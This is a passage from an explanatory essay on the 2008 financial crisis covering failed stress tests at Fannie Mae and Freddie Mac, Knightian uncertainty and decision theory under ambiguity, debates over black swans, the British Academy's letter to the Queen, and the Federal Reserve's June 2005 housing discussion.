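Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Services Authority held seminars with banks about their stress tests. Officials were surprised by how mild the scenarios were and asked why. One banker said that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. In a shock that bad, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. Haldane had expected to hear that severe shocks were hard to imagine or that the links between firms were hard to model.

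The remark came from one unnamed person, and Haldane recounted it after the rescues. He also had more direct evidence that the tests played little part in running the banks. When officials later asked banks to estimate the effects of a downturn like the one already under way, some answered that it would take months, because they did such exercises only once a year for the regulator.

*Northern Rock risk revealed in 2004* (Cohen and Giles, 2009) reported that the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority had held secret "war games" in 2004. The exercise identified the mortgage bank Northern Rock as the weak point of the banking system and showed its trouble spreading to HBOS, the country's largest mortgage lender. Northern Rock suffered a run in September 2007, and HBOS needed a rescue a year later. Officials studying how banks fail were therefore able to include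 the link missing from the Fed's simulation.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Before 2008 the United States had one official stress test that determined how much capital a firm needed. It applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of home loans by mid-2008. Congress ordered the test in 1992, and the companies' regulator spent almost a decade designing it before putting it into force in 2002.

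Both companies held more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. On September 6, 2008, about two months after the last of those quarters, the government took them over as insolvent, and the Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate loans, about three-quarters of the companies' business, to find out what had gone wrong.

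The regulator had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how borrowers behave, and never updated the estimates. In the original data, a borrower who put down less than 10 percent was about four times as likely to default as one who put down at least 40 percent. By the end of 2008, that borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Actual defaults were four to five times what the model predicted, even when Frame and colleagues ran it with actual house prices. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have cut the errors after 2006 by about half.

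The assumed fall in house prices was also too mild, at 11 percent instead of 18. The scenario followed prices in Texas and neighboring states after 1984, so prices rose slightly for two and a half years before they fell. Loans are most likely to default in their first few years, so the delay made the losses look much smaller. With an updated model that included borrowers' credit scores and local unemployment, the test would have shown a shortage of capital more than a year before the takeover. With a scenario that also matched the coming crash, it would have shown the shortage almost two years before, but nobody in 2006 had that scenario. Frame and colleagues don't count a milder scenario as proof of a bad test, since guarding against every possible crash would cost too much.

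The regulator could have corrected the old data and the mild scenario, but the test also counted only the loans that the companies already owned. More than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even with the improved model and the actual crash, the test implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Data on existing loans could not have revealed the worse ones that the companies were about to buy. In 2002, Congress's auditors considered adding future loans to the test but advised against it because the assumptions would be speculative.

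### Allowing for a wrong model

In March 2002, before the test took effect, Fannie Mae published *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag 2002), a study it had commissioned from Joseph Stiglitz, who had just won the Nobel Prize in economics, and two coauthors. They reasoned that a company with enough capital to survive the test could fail only in a shock at least as severe. They used historical data to simulate three million possible futures, mostly for interest rates, because data on loan losses were scarce. Rates fell as much as the test assumed in only 65 of these futures and rose as much in none. They put the chance of the test's conditions at less than one in 500,000, and so estimated that a government guarantee on $1 trillion of the companies' debt would cost less than $2 million on average.

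The interest-rate shocks in the test never happened, and the companies failed anyway. The calculation had assumed that the test measured their losses correctly.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for this kind of mistake. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

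A model provides only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the model is right. Suppose that figure is 0.1 percent, there is a 5 percent chance that the model is wrong, and the risk would then be 20 percent. The total is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20 ≈ 1.1 percent.

More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, and the total risk justifies spending about eleven times as much on precautions as the model's own figure would. The correction matters much less for larger probabilities. The same assumptions raise Lehman's 5 percent chance of a housing meltdown to only 5.75 percent.

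Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that the reasoning about the guarantee on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was flawed and, if so, only a 1 percent chance of failure. Those two chances multiply to about 1 in 2,000, which raises the expected cost of the guarantee from $2 million to about $500 million. Stiglitz and colleagues had noted that the cost would still be modest if their estimate was off by a factor of ten, but in this example it is off by a factor of about 250.

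Ord and colleagues argue that when a model's estimate is close to zero, a flawed model is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because almost any other value is higher. Their method is harder to defend against the objection that both new numbers, the chance that the model is wrong and the risk if it is, are guesses. For the first, they use retraction rates for scientific papers as a rough guide and suggest that at least one paper in a thousand is seriously flawed. For the second, an official with no better idea could use the 4 percent base rate of crises. Using 4 percent in the first example lowers the total to 0.3 percent, still three times the model's figure.

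They also recommend checking an estimate with a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. Before 2008, a bank could point to dozens of others with similar VaR figures, but the similarity was poor confirmation because the banks had all used the same method on data from the same calm years.

### Stress tests since 2008

In early 2009 American officials tested the 19 largest banks. Investors believed the results, partly because, as Frame and colleagues note, the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise the money itself. The Federal Reserve then made the tests annual. It writes new scenarios each year, which avoids the fixed assumptions of the Fannie Mae test. But the main test still measures how a recession would reduce a bank's capital. It assumes that the bank stays about the same size, and it leaves out the possibility that depositors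 withdraw their money and force the bank to sell assets quickly.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. It had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to take out another $100 billion the next. The Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenario for 2022 had combined a deep recession with short-term rates near zero, but the Fed raised its rate by 4.5 percentage points over the following year. Silicon Valley Bank had not taken that test, and under rules relaxed a few years earlier it would not have faced one until 2024. Passing would have proved little, because the scenario included neither the rise in rates nor the run. Even the discredited test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had included both a large rise and a large fall in rates.

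The Federal Reserve has since experimented with broader scenarios. In 2024 it examined what would happen if banks suddenly had to pay much more to keep their deposits, and if five large hedge funds failed at once. These exercises do not affect how much capital a bank must hold. In October 2025 the Fed also proposed publishing its stress-test models and asking for comments before making major changes. Outsiders could find errors, but banks could also learn which risks the models miss. Frame and colleagues suspect that a similar duty to publish everything was one reason the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never updated its model.

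The Bank of England has come closest to testing how firms' reactions affect one another, as Haldane proposed in 2009. In an exercise that ended in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds described how they would respond to a market shock. The Bank worked out how their combined responses would affect markets, then asked them to respond again. Some funds had counted on borrowing that the banks did not intend to provide. Neither side could have discovered this by testing itself alone. The Bank began a second exercise, on private equity and private credit, in December 2025. These exercises rely on what firms expect to do in a panic, and in a real one firms may sell or stop lending sooner than they predicted.

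## Knightian uncertainty, unknown unknowns and the 'unthinkable'

An exercise like the Bank of England's can show how firms expect to behave in a panic, but not how likely a panic is. Some economists believe nobody could have known that probability before 2008, because history offers too few comparable cases to estimate it. Others think nobody had imagined some parts of the crisis. Officials can prepare for a danger without knowing its probability, but they can only keep some general reserve against one they have never thought of.

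### Measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they can't. A champagne maker loses some bottles because they burst, but the share hardly changes from year to year, so the maker can treat the loss as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory has no such record to consult. In a passage that the magazine Limn quotes in its issue on systemic risk, Knight explained that nobody can form a group of similar instances in such cases, because each situation is "in a high degree unique".

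By this standard, a single household's default was a risk in 2005, since lenders had records of millions of loans. A national fall in house prices was closer to uncertainty. An analyst could have compared it with foreign housing booms or past banking crises, but each comparison would have given a different answer.

In *A Treatise on Probability*, published the same year, John Maynard Keynes treated a probability as the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, and thought people often can't express that degree as a number. He also distinguished a probability from its weight, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind it. Two analysts might both give a housing crash a 5 percent chance, one after studying a hundred foreign booms and the other after looking at American prices since 1972. The first analyst's probability has more weight. Dow (2019) explains in *Risk and uncertainty*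 that Keynes saw uncertainty as a matter of degree and measurable risk as a special case.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied this to investment. He wrote that our knowledge of the future is "fluctuating, vague and uncertain", and said of questions such as the rate of interest in twenty years' time, "We simply do not know."

### Ellsberg's urn and the worst-case rule

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices follow certain rules of consistency acts as if they assigned a probability to every event. If reasonable people follow those rules, Knight's distinction makes no practical difference. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a case in which many reasonable people break them.

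An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, since they know that 30 balls are red. Most people would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", since they know that 60 balls are black or yellow.

No estimate of the number of black balls fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black should think there are fewer than 30 black balls, but someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" should think there are more than 30, because yellow wins in both of those last two bets. Ellsberg asked colleagues to make choices like these but did not run a controlled experiment. He reported that several of them, including Savage, kept to their answers after seeing the conflict. He concluded that nobody could infer probabilities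 from such choices "even approximately", although the people making them were being deliberate and orderly.

In 1989 two economists proposed a rule that produces this behavior. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, describe a person who has a set of probabilities, C, and not just one. The person values an option f at

V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], taken over every p in C,

where u is the value of each outcome to the person and E_p is the average using probability p. In words, the person works out how good each option is under the probability least favorable to it, then picks the option with the best result. In the urn, the share of black balls could be anything from zero to two-thirds. At worst, a bet on red wins a third of the time and a bet on black never wins. "Red or yellow" wins a third of the time at worst, and "black or yellow" always wins two-thirds of the time. The rule therefore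 picks red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second.

Now consider an asset that gains 10 if there is no crash and loses 60 if there is one. If p is the probability of a crash, the expected gain is

10(1 − p) − 60p = 10 − 70p.

An investor knows only that p lies between 2 and 20 percent.

| Probability of a crash | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8.6 |
| 5% | 6.5 |
| 11% (middle of the range) | 2.3 |
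| 14.3% | 0 |
| 20% | −4 |

An investor who puts the chance of a crash at 5 percent buys the asset. One who follows the maxmin rule assumes the worst case, 20 percent, and refuses to buy because the expected loss is 4. The maxmin investor won't bet against the asset either, because that would lose 8.6 on average if the chance of a crash is only 2 percent.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper that Gilboa and Schmeidler both worked on, distinguishes two standards for such a choice. Under the objective standard, it is rational to choose one option over another only if the chosen option does at least as well under every probability in the set. Neither buying the asset nor refusing it meets this standard. The investor still has to choose, and the maxmin rule is one way to decide.

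### Whether a careful person can always state odds

Economists in Savage's tradition, often called Bayesians, reply that people can always find their own odds if they try. Milton Friedman denied that Knight's distinction was valid and wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event" (quoted in Kay 2020, *Radical Uncertainty*). *Discussion of Radical Uncertainty* (Rochet 2020) restates Friedman's practical suggestion that the way to find the probability of an event people can describe is to open a market in bets on it.

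An investor who says the chance of a crash is unknown might be asked to price a ticket that pays $100 if the crash happens. Most people would pay $1 and refuse to pay $50, and further questions narrow the range between those prices. The maxmin investor will buy the ticket below $2, sell it above $20, and do neither in between. The Bayesian objects that investors often can't avoid taking a position. Citigroup already owned senior CDO tranches in 2007, so it had to keep them or sell them, and either choice amounted to a bet on the probability of a crash.

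Another weakness of the maxmin rule is that the decision depends on the upper limit of the probability range, which is hard to justify. Someone who can't justify a probability of 5 percent will also have trouble justifying a range of 2 to 20 percent. Yet the investor buys if the upper limit is 14 percent and refuses if it is 15. A Bayesian who thinks every figure between 2 and 20 percent is equally plausible would use the average, 11 percent, and buy.

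In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England during the crisis, rejected the Bayesian view and argued that Keynes and Knight had been right. In an earlier article, *Embrace radical uncertainty*, they wrote that the other side won partly because a world of probabilities was convenient to describe mathematically. Their main point is that people often can't list the possible outcomes, let alone give odds on them. In a 2023 brief for SUERF, a European association for research on finance, Kay denies that the coronavirus pandemic was a "black swan" but also thinks it makes no sense to describe all such uncertainty with probabilities.

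Kay and King want forecasters to ask "What is going on here?" and be willing to admit that they don't know. They often return to President Obama's decision to raid a house in Abbottabad where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Advisers' estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from about 30 to 95 percent. Obama called it "50/50", which Kay and King take to mean that he didn't know, and they praise him for making a decision without combining the estimates. UnHerd's *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020) criticizes this approach. The raid is a poor example for Kay and King, because Obama would presumably not have sent the helicopters if every adviser had said 2 percent. He needed to know only whether the chance was high enough, but that is still a judgment about probability.

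In the case of 2008, the Bayesian reply works well for house prices. Lehman's analysts published odds on a crash, and from May 2006 investors could bet on house prices through a Chicago exchange. The reply works less well for a run by short-term lenders on investment vehicles that held AAA securities, because a market can price only an event that someone has described.

Kay and King also blame the crisis itself on people who mistook radical uncertainty for manageable risk, according to Law & Liberty's *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Lies We Tell Ourselves about the Difference*. This is persuasive about the rating agencies, whose default probabilities were far more precise than their data justified. But uncertainty is a weak excuse for officials who did nothing. If the chance of a disaster is between 2 and 20 percent, a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worthwhile throughout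 that range. The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters only for expensive precautions. One that costs 10 is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10 percent, and someone without a well-founded probability can't tell whether it is.

### The calm before 2007 and the panic after it

Before 2007, investors eagerly bought mortgage securities and charged very little for the risk. They should have been reluctant to buy if investors dislike uncertainty and those years were full of it.

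Caballero and Krishnamurthy (2008), in *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode*, use Knightian uncertainty to explain only the panic. In their model, sudden needs for cash may hit firms in waves. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a first wave, in which half of all firms need cash, and a 10 percent chance overall that a second wave follows and hits the other half. Firms know these probabilities, but no firm knows which wave it would be in. The average firm has a 10 percent chance of being hit in the first wave and a 5 percent chance in the second.

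Each firm fears being hit in the second wave, when the cash may have run out. If its worst plausible estimate puts its chances of being hit in the first wave and in the second at 7.5 percent each, it will save as much for the second wave as for the first, provided that leftover cash is worth little to it. But if every firm really had a 7.5 percent chance of being hit in the second wave, that wave would have to be 15 percent likely, and all the firms know that its probability is 10 percent. Together they are guarding against a situation they know is impossible. As a result, much of their cash usually sits idle, while the firms hit in the first wave go short.

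A central bank can help by promising to provide cash if a second wave comes. Firms then release some of their own cash for the first wave, so the promise does more good than the money alone would. A promise to help in the first wave has the opposite effect, because firms move even more of their savings to the second wave.

Caballero and Krishnamurthy support their account by comparing pairs of similar shocks. In 1970 the Penn Central railroad defaulted on top-rated commercial paper, and many other companies temporarily lost access to that market. Mercury Finance defaulted on a similar scale in 1997 without such a reaction. The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 frightened markets, but the large losses of the hedge fund Amaranth in 2006 barely disturbed them. A simple dislike of large losses would not explain why investors reacted so differently, so they infer that people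 panic when a shock is new and makes them doubt their models.

This is suggestive evidence from a handful of cases. The model requires both uncertainty and a shortage of cash, so Amaranth's failure in 2006 could have caused little disruption either because uncertainty was low or because lenders had plenty of money. The panic of August 2007 does fit the model, since investors had little experience of losses on AAA mortgage securities and refused to fund even vehicles with hardly any subprime exposure.

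In the earlier example, a little bad news is enough to make a maxmin investor refuse the asset. Suppose investors at first believe the chance of a crash is between 2 and 8 percent. Even at 8 percent the expected gain is 4.4, so a maxmin investor buys. Then top-rated securities lose money, and the upper limit rises to 20 percent. The maxmin investor now refuses the asset, while an investor who uses the middle of the range raises their estimate from 5 to 11 percent and still buys.

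Caballero and Krishnamurthy write that their model is "silent on what triggers the episode", and it also doesn't explain why the range was so narrow beforehand. A possible answer comes from Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that people who can't calculate the future fall back on conventions. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, that current prices reflect a correct view of it, and that other people probably know better than they do. In a passage that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reprints, he warned that this "practice of calmness and immobility" rests on a flimsy foundation and can break down suddenly.

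The political scientists Stephen Nelson and Peter Katzenstein developed this idea in a 2014 article on the crisis. They studied financial innovation and the deliberations of American monetary officials, and argued that people facing uncertainty rely on social conventions instead of calculation. *Incomplete Control*, a related study of power in finance, adds that conventions can lead traders and regulators to experience deep uncertainty as measurable risk. Credit ratings are one such convention. An investor who bought a AAA security did not have to form a view about Nevada house prices, because other investors, banks and regulators accepted the rating too.

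This account explains both the calm and the sudden panic, since a shared convention keeps people calm and its failure alarms them all at once. It also explains why firms used the same numbers with little evidence behind them, such as the rating agencies' default correlation. But it is hard to test, because the claim that conventions hold until they break can fit any calm followed by any panic. The neglected-risk models of Gennaioli and colleagues produce the same sequence. The calm is therefore poor evidence for Knightian uncertainty, which can explain people's behavior only once they notice it.

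### Possibilities missing from the list

Everyone who draws from the urn knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow. An unknown unknown, by contrast, is an outcome that the decision-maker hasn't thought of. Decision theorists call this unawareness, and it differs from giving an outcome a probability of zero. Someone who thinks a national fall in house prices is impossible has considered it and can say what evidence would change their mind, which someone who has never thought of it can't do.

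Bayes' rule, the usual rule for revising beliefs, can only shift probability among possibilities already on a list or rule some of them out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010; final version 2013) extends the theory to lists that grow. Karni and Vierø build the list from the actions a person can take and the consequences each might have. Each state of the world specifies one consequence for every action. For example, if an investor can buy mortgage securities or government bonds, and each purchase can end in full repayment or a loss, there are four states.

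The investor can then discover something in three ways:

- A new consequence, such as owning a sound security that nobody will buy. With three possible consequences for each of two actions, there are nine states.
- A new action, such as buying a credit default swap. With three actions and two consequences there are eight states, and each of the original four has split into two.
- A new link between a known action and a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about yellow fever, but not that mosquitoes carried it, and the bowls gave the mosquitoes a place to breed.

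Their rule says that the old possibilities keep their relative odds. If s and t are two states on the original list, π is the old probability and π′ the new one, then

π′(s) / π′(t) = π(s) / π(t).

Suppose a bank's managers think the coming year will bring a profit (80 percent), a small loss (15 percent) or a large loss from defaults (5 percent). They then learn that a bank with good assets can fail because its lenders refuse to renew their loans, and they give this a 10 percent chance. The other probabilities shrink in proportion, to 72, 13.5 and 4.5 percent, so a profit is still sixteen times as likely as a large loss from defaults.

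The rule does not specify where the managers' 10 percent comes from. Karni and Vierø admit this but think ordinary Bayesian theory has the same gap, since it does not specify what people should believe before the evidence arrives. The comparison is logically fair, but it would have been little help to a manager in August 2007, who needed to know how likely the new danger was and had no experience of it.

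Other researchers doubt that the old odds should always stay the same. A bank that loses its funding must sell assets, which lowers prices and causes more defaults. Learning about runs is therefore a reason to think large credit losses more likely than before. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) presents a model in which relative odds can change after a discovery. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) argues that one reason they might change is that a discovery often brings ordinary evidence with it. Managers who discover that runs are possible by watching one happen also learn that a profit this year is unlikely.

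Someone who points out a new danger may gain from doing so. A hedge fund that has bet against mortgage securities would benefit if their owners became frightened. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers this problem in a model where one party can make another aware of new possibilities. It applies Karni and Vierø's rule only to the possibilities that the newly informed party can't rule out after considering the other's motives.

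People can also suspect that their list of possible consequences is incomplete. Karni and Vierø (2016) model a person who expects to discover consequences that are now unimaginable, and who assigns a probability to the discovery and a value to whatever is discovered. A bank that held extra capital without a specific risk in mind would be acting on such a belief.

### Whether 2008 was a black swan

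In *The Black Swan* (2007), the former trader Nassim Taleb defined a black swan as an event that meets three criteria. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. Its impact is extreme. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it seem predictable.

Many readers applied the label to the crisis that began the same year. A book review from Wharton (2017) says the subprime debacle "neatly fits the model". The crisis clearly meets the criterion of extreme impact, but it is much more doubtful that it meets the criterion of surprise, because banking crises had followed housing and credit booms many times, and Baker, Shiller and Rajan had each described part of the sequence in print.

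Taleb himself came to deny that the 2008 crisis was a black swan. In the book's second edition, in 2010, he compared it to the crash of a plane with an incompetent pilot, which is only a matter of time. *The Black Swan*, a page on his website Fooled by Randomness, collects his warnings from the first edition, in which he described Fannie Mae as "sitting on a barrel of dynamite" and worried that mergers had made banks too alike. His earlier statements were less clear. During the crisis, Overcoming Bias' *White Swans* criticized an article in which he had implied that the collapse of financial companies was a black swan, and pointed out that homebuyers and politicians had made similar mistakes without any statistical models.

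A footnote Taleb added to a later edition partly resolves the disagreement. He wrote that a black swan is "not an objective phenomenon" but depends on what the observer knows. The attacks of September 11, 2001, were a black swan for the victims but not for the hijackers. By this definition, the crisis could be a black swan for a retired couple with money in a supposedly safe fund, but not for Taleb. Calling the crisis a black swan therefore doesn't settle whether officials could have foreseen it, which depends on what each of them knew.

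### Four meanings of "unthinkable"

People who call an event unthinkable may mean any of four things. The table gives the evidence that would support each meaning and the remedy that would address it.

| Meaning | Evidence for it | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Never conceived | No earlier record mentions the event or the link that caused it | Advice from outsiders, open-ended exercises |
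| Conceived but not recalled | Earlier documents describe it, but later decisions take no account of it | Checklists, regular drills |
| Judged impossible | Someone considered it and put the chance at or near zero | Comparison with other countries and periods |
| Not sayable | People expressed the worry in private but avoided it in public | Protection for people who speak up |

Most bank analysts dismissed a national fall in house prices as impossible, or at least very unlikely. Hardly anyone in finance could have missed the idea, because the popular press had discussed it for years. Lehman put the probability at 5 percent and printed the word "meltdown" in a report for customers, so the subject was not taboo, though the wish to sell securities may have kept the published odds low.

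A run in short-term funding is harder to classify. Lenders had abandoned commercial paper in 1970 and again in 1998, and Rajan had warned central bankers of something similar in 2005. Yet neither the Federal Reserve's simulation that summer nor the banks' own risk models included a run. For the people who built those models, a run seems best described as "conceived but not recalled". The form it took in August 2007, when lenders fled top-rated securities because nobody could tell who held the bad ones, may have been new to nearly everyone.

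Donald Kohn's case, however, fits none of the four meanings. He had considered Rajan's warning and answered it, but he expected a crisis in markets to do less harm than it did.

British officials had conceived of a run, because their secret exercise in 2004 traced one from Northern Rock to HBOS. They also had a good reason to keep quiet. If the Bank of England had announced that Northern Rock was the weak point of the system, depositors and lenders might have started the run that day. Officials could warn about high house prices more safely, because such a warning may slow a boom but can't cause a bank run within hours.

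The failure of AIG was unthinkable in different ways to different people. Warren Buffett had described in 2003 how a downgrade could ruin a derivatives dealer. In 2006 Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed what the downgrade of a "top name" would do to the market for credit derivatives. Caballero and Krishnamurthy, who cite him, write that participants knew such a downgrade would come at some point but had no history from which to predict what would follow. This is a plain case of Knightian uncertainty, although the uncertainty was about this type of event rather than AIG specifically.

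Joseph Cassano, who ran the AIG unit that sold the swaps, told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which the company lost even one dollar on them. Several of his superiors, including the chief executive, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that until AIG's trading partners asked for collateral that summer, they had not known the swaps could require it. If so, they were unaware of a link of the kind that Karni and Vierø describe. They knew about the swaps and knew that a company can run out of cash, but not that one could lead to the other. Their testimony deserves some caution because they gave it after the rescue, when it was better for them to seem ignorant than reckless.

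### The British Academy's letter to the Queen

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum on the question in June 2009. The economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy summarized the discussion in a letter to her. Besley and Hennessy (2009) concluded in *The Global Financial Crisis* that the failure had many causes but was "principally a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people", who had not understood the risks to the system as a whole.

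A failure of imagination is a good explanation if people never conceived of an event, and a fair one if they had forgotten it. It is a poor explanation for the response to house prices, because people who hear a warning and reject it have made an error of judgment. Besley and Hennessy themselves write that "Many people did foresee the crisis", though not its exact form, timing or ferocity, and that many had warned about rising house prices in Britain and America.

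The verdict fits the spread of losses better. The letter argues that risk managers at one major bank, which reputedly had 4,000 of them, looked at particular loans and securities but lost sight of the whole. The division of labor at the rating agencies had a similar effect. But officials also needed data on firms' positions, because even a very imaginative official in 2006 would not have known which firms held the risk. Caballero and Krishnamurthy suggest that authorities prepare for a panic partly by making the positions of major firms common knowledge.

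Much of the letter also describes causes other than a lack of imagination. Besley and Hennessy write of wishful thinking, hubris and a "psychology of denial", and say that nobody wanted to believe their judgment could be faulty. People can deny only what they have already imagined. Imagining the crash would also have done little for an official who lacked the power to act, and the letter mentions doubts about whether the authorities had the right instruments, as well as the lack of any single authority with jurisdiction over the whole problem. It also describes a broad consensus that it was better to clean up after a bubble than to prevent one.

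The verdict is especially hard to apply to Britain, because the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority had rehearsed the failure of Northern Rock five years before the letter. Serving or former officials of all three institutions took part in the forum. The exercise shows that British officials had thought about the domestic part of the crisis, but not that they had imagined the whole of it, which also involved American mortgages, CDOs and AIG.

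Other economists quickly wrote to the Queen with their own explanations. On July 29, a week after the original letter, the Progressive Economics Forum's *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) called the claim about imagination "tendentious" and blamed an economics profession that had become arrogant and closed-minded. In August, a group led by Geoffrey Hodgson agreed with parts of the Academy's answer in *Letter to the Queen*, but thought it inadequate because it overlooked how economists are trained, with too much mathematical technique and too little history and knowledge of institutions. Both criticisms could explain why economists left banks out of their models, but not why a bank's managers didn't act, since they didn't need an economic model to know that the bank borrowed overnight.

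The appropriate remedy depends on the explanation. Besley and Hennessy proposed that government departments, the Bank and the regulator develop a shared capability for "horizon-scanning", so that the Queen would never need to ask her question again. This would help with dangers that nobody had conceived, but would have done little about house prices, which were already in plain view.

Besley and Hennessy partly revised their original verdict after a second forum in December 2009. In a follow-up letter, they quoted the view that the regulator had spent much of the decade on how firms treated their customers, that the Bank of England had concentrated on monetary policy and "pared back its financial stability wing", and that the Treasury had failed to bring the two bodies' work together.

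## How warnings were lost inside central banks, the IMF and banks

The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years, so outsiders can check whether it too neglected financial stability. In June 2005, a year before house prices peaked, its leaders discussed housing at length and came away reassured.

### The Federal Reserve's housing discussion in June 2005

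The FOMC brings together the Federal Reserve's governors in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. On June 29, 2005, it began a two-day meeting with five staff presentations on housing. It was the committee's most intensive discussion of housing before the crisis, according to *What Were They Thinking* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015), a study of the Fed's records from those years.

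Joshua Gallin, an economist on the Washington staff, compared house prices with rents, as Dean Baker had done in 2002, and warned that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent. Richard Peach of the New York Fed thought solid fundamentals could explain the high prices. Andreas Lehnert, another Washington economist, thought the worries about mortgage lending were overstated, because rising prices had given homeowners more equity and mortgage insurers had unusually large reserves. Glenn Rudebusch compared ways of responding to a bubble without recommending one, and John Williams presented the simulation in which a 20 percent fall in prices did modest damage.

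Lehnert's point about equity was less reassuring than it seemed, because average equity can look healthy while many recent buyers are in danger. Suppose one family borrowed $90,000 to buy a $100,000 house, which then rose in value to $120,000, and another family borrowed $108,000 to buy the house next door at that price. If prices fall by Gallin's 20 percent, both houses are worth $96,000. The first family still has $6,000 of equity, but the second owes $12,000 more than its house is worth.

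The committee members disagreed as well. William Poole of the St. Louis Fed suggested, "just for the hell of it", that property values were too low. Jack Guynn of the Atlanta Fed was much more worried, and *The FOMC Debates the Housing Bubble in 2005*, on the economics blog Calculated Risk (2011), quotes him at length. Developers in Miami were planning or building 61,000 condominiums, eight times as many as they had built in the previous decade. People laughed when Guynn handed the head of the research staff a picture of the projects so that he could "continue to worry a little bit along with me". Guynn's bank supervisors called the local market "an accident waiting to happen" and expected banks to lose money on loans to developers rather than on ordinary mortgages. But even Guynn thought the local excesses probably posed no systemic risk to the country.

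Susan Bies, a governor who had managed risk at a bank, came closer to identifying the mechanism of the crisis. She noted that adjustable-rate mortgages had grown from 16 to 50 percent of new loans in twelve months, and that private firms were securitizing many of the unusual ones. "Where does the market discipline kick in?" she asked. Supervisors could object if banks bought the junior tranches, but in many cases banks seemed to be passing the risk on. Mark Olson, another governor with a background in banking, wondered whether investors in mortgage securities would be the last to recognize the risk in them. Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed raised the danger of new and untested credit derivatives.

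Bies was right to ask her question, but she should have asked it about the most senior tranches, which several large banks kept. By the end of the second day she was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and plenty of capital. Minehan called the presentations reassuring, and Michael Moskow of the Chicago Fed found them comforting. The committee discussed tighter regulation at some length but largely dismissed it as undesirable or unnecessary.

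Financial markets seemed to support this conclusion. The New York Fed's *FOMC Background Material* (2005), a staff briefing dated two days before the meeting, notes that low volatility and low risk premiums reflected the staff's "benign assessment of the risks". But investors were calm partly because they trusted the Fed to handle any trouble, so their calm was weak confirmation.

The Federal Reserve (2005) published minutes of the meeting three weeks later. *Federal Reserve on Housing (June Minutes)* (Calculated Risk, 2005) reproduces a passage in which the committee acknowledged that housing prices were very high relative to incomes or rents, then listed influences that supported them, including low mortgage rates and financial innovation. Press reports such as the Los Angeles Times' *Fed Won't Target Housing Market* gave the practical conclusion that the Fed would not target housing.

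Guynn had not asked for a different policy in public. In May 2005, according to a collection of officials' remarks by the research firm Wrightson, he said that he did not raise housing as something the Fed had "a tool to deal directly with". He had told a 2004 FOMC meeting that the Fed's low interest rates might be partly responsible for the rise in house prices. HuffPost's *Greenspan Wanted Housing-Bubble Dissent Kept Secret* reports that the minutes of that meeting played down his concern. In that one remark about house prices, Guynn did not discuss how losses would spread, so the article gives it too much weight when it claims that heeding him could have prevented the crash of 2008.

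### Edward Gramlich's proposal

Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor from 1997 to 2005, told the June meeting that foreclosures were "a big problem in certain neighborhoods". Around 2000 he had tried to address the lending behind them by privately suggesting to Greenspan that the Fed send examiners into the consumer-lending companies owned by bank holding companies. The Fed had the authority to do this but did not use it routinely. Gramlich told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007 that he had not pursued the idea because Greenspan opposed it. Greenspan told the newspaper that examining so many small lenders would have taken a huge effort, might have found little, and could have reduced the supply of subprime credit.

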